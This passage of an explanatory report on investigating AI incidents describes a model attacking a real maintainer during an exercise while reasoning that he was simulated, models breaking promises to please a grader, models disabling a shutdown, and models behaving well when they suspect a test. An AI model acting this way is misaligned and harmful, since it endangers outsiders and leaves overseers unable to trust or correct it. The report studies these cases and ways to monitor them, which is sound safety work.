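Editing the summary changes what the model has been told but doesn't necessarily change what it believes, so Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the model about its situation, separately from the replays. After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked when it resumed the task with the same summaries.

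This could mean that the model knew its target was real and attacked regardless, or that it reached different conclusions when answering a question and when working on the exercise. In the replays with all 16 edits, the researchers asked about the maintainer after every turn, and as the attack went on, Mythos 5 said more often that the maintainer was simulated. The new evidence didn't justify this change. Another model reviewed the 25 transcripts and judged that the evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18, was neutral in six, and favoured a link in one.

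Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its responses, Mythos 5 cited a project file with instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. It also argued that the target must be part of the exercise because the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that the attack was the intended solution. In 12% of responses, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation.

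The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". If they are right, the simple explanation of the attack partly reverses cause and effect, because the model's commitment to the attack helped produce its stated belief about the target. They think the motive was probably to complete the task, but they describe their evidence as relatively indirect because they lack details of how Anthropic trained the model. They also rely heavily on the model's written reasoning and answers to questions, which may not reveal what caused an action.

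### When newer models behave better

The same researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises, each with opportunities to attack outsiders. The percentages below are the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it didn't attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | practical barriers |
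| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | practical barriers |

Two models can both have an attack rate of 0% for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about obstacles, so it might attack if attacking became easier. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that attacking would be wrong or out of scope, which sounds safer.

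But the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in 2% of runs. A newer model might refrain from attacking because it respects the limits of the exercise, because it suspects a test, or for both reasons. Removing the suspicion would bring the attacks back only if respect for the limits isn't enough alone, and we can't tell whether it is enough from runs in which the model is suspicious.

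Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or awareness of being evaluated explains the improvement.

The 32% rate could also overstate how often GPT-6 Astra would attack on the real internet. In 89% of runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, which was true in these exercises, and it may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt. An investigator still can't dismiss an attack just because the model called its surroundings simulated. Mythos 5 called real people simulated in July, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that similar remarks appeared in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, which was real work.

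### Separating two motives that normally agree

Motives are hard to identify because different ones often lead to the same action. During reinforcement learning, a grader (an automated process that scores the model's outputs) is meant to reward the behaviour that developers want. When it does, a model that aims to do what the developers want will act the same way as a model that aims only for a high score. Watching them for longer doesn't help unless they face a case where the behaviour the developers want isn't the behaviour that scores highest.

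In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated reward-seeking from other motives by changing what models believed. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what the grader and others preferred. They avoided putting these preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a stated grader preference as a trap and wrote code in the style that users wanted.

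Changing only a model's beliefs about the grader gave ambiguous results, because a model that adopts a code style after learning that the grader likes it may have inferred that users like it too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that the documents attributed to European Union law, reasoning that the leadership must endorse the law.

Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies with opposite beliefs. In one experiment, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its coding task only by using it:

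| What the documents taught | A model that follows the grader | A model that follows the leadership |
|---|---|---|
| The grader wants the task completed, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | breaks the promise | keeps the promise |
| The grader wants honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task completed | keeps the promise | breaks the promise |

If R is the rate of broken promises, the measure is

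gap = R(first row) − R(second row)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers measured this gap in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time with the beliefs in the first row and 9% with those in the second, a gap of 78 percentage points. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points.

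The two copies differ in two beliefs, so the gap alone can't distinguish following the grader from defying the leadership. A larger experiment on coding style makes defiance a less likely explanation. It set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law against each other in pairs. During training, o3 sided increasingly with the grader against each of the others, while its choices between the other three changed comparatively little.

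Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on three models, each of which they had trained to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. The exception was the user-pleasing model, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers suspect that its training had not fully overcome the original model's preference for the grader. The method also distinguished a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for this model and 33 for the original.

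This is good evidence that o3's choices came to depend more on what it thought would be rewarded. But the evidence comes from a single training run, and the invented documents may have changed the copies in unintended ways. A gap near zero would also be hard to interpret, because the model might have failed to recall the documents. The test also doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants approval to avoid being modified, since both follow the grader.

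A similar pair of copies could test whether Mythos 5 attacked because it expected a reward for completing the exercise. If so, a copy that believed the grader rewarded staying within scope should attack much less.

### Apparent resistance to shutdown

Sometimes a clearer instruction is enough to distinguish two possible motives. Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models disabled the shutdown and carried on working. This looked like self-preservation, but the goal of finishing the assigned problems could alone have led to the same behaviour.

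Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the case in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that the model treated the shutdown as an obstacle to its main task. When they rewrote the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, Gemini stopped resisting. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also stopped when given the same wording.

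The new wording distinguishes the motives because it changes what the task requires but leaves shutdown just as final. A model trying to survive would have as much reason to resist as before, while a model trying to follow instructions would have none. The result is therefore strong evidence against a self-preservation drive that overrides clear instructions in this setting. It doesn't rule out a weaker drive that changes the model's behavior only when instructions conflict, or a model that complies because the emphatic wording looks like a test.

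The order not to attack had a similar but less complete effect on Mythos 5. Ambiguous instructions could explain much of its persistence, but not the three replays in which it attacked despite the order.

### Dividing responsibility

A harmful action usually has several causes, and people then ask who was most responsible. Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). If k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on a factor, then

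degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

A factor that isn't part of any cause has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before any one supporter's vote mattered, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

In the first row of the code reviewer's table, the passing tests have a degree of 1. The user's wishes and the look of an evaluation each have a degree of 1/2, because each matters only after the other has changed. The degrees add up to 2, so they aren't shares of a whole.

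Degrees of responsibility also depend on how finely someone divides the factors. Suppose the user expressed the same wish in two messages, and either message was enough for the approval. Reversing the approval by changing the look of an evaluation would then require changing both messages too, so the degree for that look would fall from 1/2 to 1/3. A company could likewise reduce its apparent responsibility by listing more factors that would each have been enough for the harm.

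For the July incident, the measure hardly divides responsibility. The attack reached real people because the model attempted it and because the institute had given it internet access, under conditions that UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes as deliberately permissive. If either factor had been missing, no real person would have been a target, so each has a degree of 1. If a direct prohibition would have stopped the attack, its absence from the instructions also has a degree of 1. The maintainer's decision to publish the project has a degree of 1 as well, because the model couldn't have attacked the project otherwise. The measure counts the changes that would have been needed, regardless of whose duty it was to make them.

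Chockler and Halpern's separate measure of blame comes closer to what people usually mean. It is the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected, given what they knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a blame of 1/10.

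Blame can distinguish cases that responsibility treats alike. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents in which Claude models reached real computer systems because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. The people who made that mistake and the people who deliberately allowed access at the institute both made the harm possible, but they could have foreseen different things. If the institute's staff should have put the chance of such an attack at 2%, their blame for allowing access was 0.02. They would bear far more blame for making the same decision after the incident.

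Investigators can try to establish what a person knew. For Mythos 5, they would have to choose whether to rely on what it said when asked or what it wrote while attacking, and its blame score would depend mostly on that choice.

### Choosing a repair

A contrastive explanation identifies a smallest change that could have prevented the incident, but a repair also has to work in future cases. The most reliable repair may have little to do with the model's motive.

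Blocking internet access is the clearest example. As long as the barrier holds, a model can't attack outsiders through the internet, whether its motive is to finish its task, please a grader or do something else. Anthropic notes that internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cybersecurity tests. But this repair protects people only during those tests, and many useful models need internet access.

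A clearer instruction takes little effort to add and can be used wherever the model is deployed, but 12% of attacks in the replays continued despite one. That rate comes from a single scenario, and the instruction appeared in a summary, whereas operators would normally put it in the main instructions. Operators would also have to anticipate each kind of harm. Mythos 5 often searched for another route when one was closed, so forbidding one action may lead a model to another that nobody thought to forbid.

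Retraining could reach further, but the motive matters most for this repair. If Mythos 5 misjudged which actions its task allowed, more examples of respecting limits might correct the mistake. If it acts on what it expects to be rewarded, Højmark and colleagues warn that the same training may only teach it which behaviour graders reward in the settings used for training. The model would pass the next test in either case, but it would stay within its limits when it believed nobody was checking only if the original problem was a misjudgement.

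## Approving a model for use and monitoring it

An overseer deciding whether a repaired model can go back into use has to consider inputs that nobody has submitted yet. Before approving the code reviewer, the overseer might want to know that it never accepts a change whose tests fail, or that the user's wishes never affect its decisions. Both claims cover every input in a domain, and the second is an exclusion claim.

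### From single outputs to a whole domain

An abductive explanation starts from one output but also covers every other input with the same values for the chosen features, so enough of them can cover a whole domain. For the code reviewer, four explanations are enough, each covering two of the eight rows. {T, E} and {not-E, S} cover the approvals, and {not-T, E} and {not-E, not-S} cover the rejections.

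When a model has more features, a collection of explanations usually leaves most of the possible inputs uncovered. An explanation that fixes k yes-or-no features covers a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of those inputs. If each explanation fixes 20 features, a thousand explanations together cover less than 0.1% of the inputs.

The uncovered inputs may also be the ones that matter most. Suppose an overseer collects every abductive explanation of the four apparent evaluations and proves each one over the full domain. Together, these explanations cover six rows but miss the sixth and seventh, the only two where the model agrees with the user and contradicts the tests.

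Explanations also don't show whether an output was right, since a wrong approval can have a valid explanation. An overseer with a verifier can check directly, without explanations, whether any input with failing tests gets approved. The seventh row is such an input. But verifiers can check requirements like this only for small networks. Explanations are still useful for deciding what to check. For example, the E in {T, E} suggests comparing evaluations with real work.

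### Proofs that use an understanding of the mechanism

An overseer may settle for a weaker claim, that the model does well on average. Let D be the distribution of inputs and b a number to prove:

average over D of score(correct answer, model's answer) ≥ b

Running the model on every input gives the exact average, but the proof is extremely long. Setting b to zero takes no work but provides no information about the model. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed that someone who understands how a model works should be able to find a shorter proof of a good bound. Such a compact proof has two parts: a general argument that a certain calculation never overstates any model's score, and a record of that calculation for the model in question. The number of arithmetic operations in the calculation measures the proof's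 length.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs. The head gives larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

This account reduces the number of cases to check. Gross and colleagues proved that a model answers an input correctly if it answers certain simpler inputs correctly, each containing at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs group together all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for them.

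| Proof | Average accuracy guaranteed | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Also group the small numbers | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | 34.9% | about 2 million |

The cruder method loses accuracy because it lets one number take two different values in the same calculation. Range-based verifiers lose precision in the same way.

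A circuit test might replace the unexplained parts of a model with zeros or averages, but a compact proof gives them the values that would hurt the model's performance most. A supplier therefore can't pass by picking convenient replacements, and a false account of the mechanism leads to a loose bound, not a false guarantee. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs as a way to grade any causal-mechanistic explanation for both accuracy and simplicity. The results from the toy models support this, since proofs that used more of the mechanism were generally shorter, and among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter for models that fitted the account more closely.

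For approval, the main weakness of an average is that it doesn't show where the failures are. If the code reviewer should approve exactly when the tests pass, it is right in six of eight rows. A proof of 75% accuracy would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the user's wishes decide the other two. An overseer could choose a different score, such as how often the model gives the same answer with S true as with S false, which is 50% for the code reviewer. The exclusion claim requires exactly 100%, so even a proved bound of 99.9% would show only that the user's wishes rarely matter.

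The method has also proved hard to scale. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the model separately, each simplification introduced a small error. Without knowing how the errors combined, they had to assume the worst, which made the bound useless. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct such proofs without writing each one by hand. It uses a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations in many layers with one shared list of features. The error in this description grows from layer to layer:

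error at layer l ≤ K × (error at layer l − 1) + new error at layer l

K is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 in every layer, ten layers can magnify an early error by a factor of up to 1,024.

The researchers worked mainly with a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. They obtained meaningful bounds for individual layers but not for the whole model. Part of the new error comes from several features acting on the same neuron, so they trained crosscoders to concentrate each neuron's input in one feature. Keeping only the largest feature at each neuron then preserved 63% of the performance that the full description recovered, up from 10%. This should make shorter proofs possible, but an overseer approving a model needs a bound for the whole model.

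### Estimates that can be revised

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, has developed this idea under the name "heuristic arguments". A heuristic argument estimates what a computation will do from its structure, and treats quantities as independent until someone points out a connection. Unlike a proof, the estimate may no longer hold once someone learns a new fact.

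The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. If the conditions are independent and each has a one-in-a-million chance, the chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three chances separately takes about three million samples, whereas observing the combination would take about 10¹⁸. If the conditions share a hidden cause, the estimate could be far too low until someone supplies information about that cause.

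The center calls an estimate mechanistic if it doesn't rely on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose we estimate from a simple argument that a network's average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs we try. A sampling estimate would be 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, unless an explanation connects those 100 results to the rest. The mechanistic estimate seems overcautious for ordinary software, but it makes more sense for a model that may behave differently when tested.

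According to the center's matching sampling principle, every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that lets an estimator do at least as well as sampling. In the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the network, the estimator should achieve

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the outputs

An explanation could satisfy this requirement by stating the answer, so the full version requires estimates that are good on average for randomly chosen questions about the network. The center doesn't expect people to read these explanations, which may be as incomprehensible as the network. An algorithm would use the explanation to give the overseer a number.

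The clearest results so far are for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates a network's expected output without running any inputs through it. The algorithm starts with a statistical description of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, tracking averages, how activations vary together and more complex patterns. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions had a squared error roughly 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling with the same amount of computation. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

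The algorithm did particularly well on rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. A sample of that size would usually contain no such event. This is the most promising result for approval, because the failures that worry overseers may be too rare to show up in testing.

But these networks had random weights and simple random inputs, and the reported accuracy is an average over many networks, so it isn't guaranteed for any particular one. Training adds structure that the algorithm doesn't yet take into account. The center's earlier work included trained transformers, and the talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using the network's internals beat naive sampling there too.

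The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to record the structure in a network as training adds it. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that its finished code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and the same might be possible for a network's weights. If so, an overseer might need access to the training run as well as the finished model.

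### Flagging an output produced for the wrong reason

Monitoring a model is easier than approving it because a monitor judges each output as the model produces it. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes judging outputs by the reasons for them. In its example, a model predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. In normal cases, the cameras show a diamond because it is there. If a robber swaps in a perfect-looking fake, the predicted picture stays the same, but the usual explanation no longer accounts for it, so the monitor should raise an alarm.

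More formally, let f be some measure of the model's output and x* a new input. The monitor asks how much of

f(x*) − average of f over the normal cases

comes from the same reasons that explain the variation among normal cases. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, while this method looks for unusual processing, which can occur even on an ordinary input. The center turned to heuristic arguments for the explanation because it didn't expect anyone to prove why a complex model predicts that a diamond will stay where it is.

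The code reviewer with two internal routes shows what such a monitor could add. Suppose the normal cases are all inputs that look like evaluations, where every approval comes through the test route. In the fifth row, the tests pass and the user wants approval, but the input looks like real work. A monitor that checks reasons would flag the approval because it came through the user route. A monitor that checks only outputs would find nothing wrong, since approval is the right answer.

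Abductive explanations wouldn't reveal the difference reliably, because {T, S} explains the approvals in both the first row and the fifth. Actual causes would reveal it if the causal model includes the routes. In the first row, the causes are T and E. In the fifth, they are S and the fact that the input doesn't look like an evaluation.

It is hard to say when two reasons count as the same. A code change written in an unfamiliar programming language might activate parts of the network that no normal case used, even if the model reviews it properly. A narrow definition of the usual reason would cause false alarms, but a broad one could miss a real problem. For example, a model might behave well only because this serves a hidden aim, and later cause harm for the same underlying reason. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* states that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical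 conjecture, and that ARC has mostly made it a low priority.

Researchers have nonetheless tested simple versions. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) used internal activations to detect when language models switched to faulty rules they had learned in training. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The models weren't trying to deceive anyone, so the results don't show whether the detectors would catch deliberate deception. The center's original proposal suggests a harder test, in which the defender commits to a detection method before an attacker plants a hidden behaviour in the model.

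### Whether anyone can certify that a model isn't deceptive

The most important exclusion claim about an advanced model may be that it isn't deceiving its overseers. Many researchers have hoped that interpretability could establish this, because a deceptive model can produce whatever answers people want, but its internal computations should be harder to fake. Neel Nanda, who once shared this hope, argued in 2025 that interpretability is unlikely to provide such assurance for systems much smarter than people.

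Part of Nanda's argument is that the tools miss some things and describe others wrongly. Researchers also have no independent record of what a network is doing, so they can't tell how much they have missed. A model may have a long tail of messy special cases alongside its clear mechanisms. He guesses that deception would involve the clear mechanisms. A capable model might also learn to organise its calculations in ways that the tools can't read.

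He also asks how much of a model researchers would have to understand to rule out deception even without such evasion, and whether 90% would be enough or they would need 99.99%. Failing to find a deceptive mechanism would show little, although finding one would be valuable evidence. He doubts behavioural tests just as much, and recommends combining imperfect methods, such as using a probe that takes little compute to decide when to run a check that takes more.

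Others expect more of interpretability. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues that tracing a model's internal goals can reveal deception that behavioural tests miss, and that developers should design models to be interpretable from the start. It also acknowledges that current methods don't scale well to the largest models. In a 2025 essay, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Nanda could accept that goal, since detecting most problems doesn't require certifying that none remain.

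The Alignment Research Center offers a more direct reply, because its estimator would have to account for the whole network instead of searching it for a suspicious part. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, the center's executive director, describes two bets behind this approach. The first, which he thinks is very likely to be right, is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. The second, which he considers less than 50% likely, is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network to produce the behaviour. He gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

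Nanda is right about what current methods can certify, since none of these replies includes a method that works on a large trained model. His forecast for future methods is less certain, and he admits he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. Christiano is already hiring someone to automate more of the center's work.

### What developers report from inside their models

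Developers publish a system card with each major model that describes how they tested it. Recent cards use evidence from inside the model mainly to report that something is present. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 states that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. The card also reports that the model sometimes suspects it is being evaluated without saying so in its text.

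If these findings are correct, they undermine the reassuring claims that the model didn't know better and that its text would reveal any suspicion of a test. They don't show that either kind of awareness influenced what the model did. Anthropic's researchers checked whether suspicion of a test influenced another model by suppressing its internal representations of being evaluated, and deceptive behaviour rose by more than it had in recent earlier models. This suggests that some of the model's good behaviour depended on suspecting a test. The intervention could also have disrupted other parts of the model, so the size of the effect is hard to interpret.

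Internal evidence doesn't seem to determine the overall verdict. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, and it had learned about those incidents from the models' behaviour.

OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring for GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also monitors all external use in which Astra can operate tools.

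Fewer flags could mean better behaviour or behaviour that is harder to detect. The news site Transformer reports that OpenAI wrote in its system card that if Astra secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quotes Apollo Research, which tested the model and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra so often recognised evaluations. Neither company's evidence comes close to ruling out deception.

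### What the person affected can ask for

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used for credit scoring, recruitment and asylum claims. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

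Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for these high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal didn't change the date of Article 86, but it would postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk. It is therefore debatable how much a person can demand in the meantime.

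The article doesn't specify a formal notion of explanation, but its wording fits actual causes best because it concerns a single past decision. Suppose a bank officer rejects a loan application that has both a low AI score and missing documents, and either would have been enough for rejection. The score fails the but-for test, so the bank could report that the AI system made no difference. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the score is part of a joint cause, which describes its role more fairly.

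A decision can have many causes, so the bank also has to choose the "main elements". It could rank the causes by their degree of responsibility. An abductive explanation is less suitable on its own because it can leave out a fact that mattered, but it would help an applicant check whether the bank treats similar people alike. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs a contrastive explanation.

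A bank that buys its scoring system may not have access to the network's weights, but it can usually rerun an application with different facts. To do this properly, it needs to know how the facts depend on one another.

| Decision | Claim needed | Notion that states it | What overseers can establish today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a model because it performs well | Its average score over the domain is at least b | A performance bound with a compact proof | Useful proofs for toy transformers; estimates from samples for large models |
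| Approve a model because a factor never matters | The factor is irrelevant to every output in the domain | No abductive explanation of any output contains the factor | Proofs for small networks; for large models, only that searches found no counterexample |
| Monitor a model in use | This output arose for the usual reasons | Actual causes, compared with those in normal cases | Detectors catch some known problems, but nobody has a precise definition of "the usual reasons" |
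| Inform the person affected | What role the AI system played, and which facts mattered most | Actual causes, ranked by degree of responsibility | Individual causes, by rerunning the case with changed facts; complete lists only for models with few variables |
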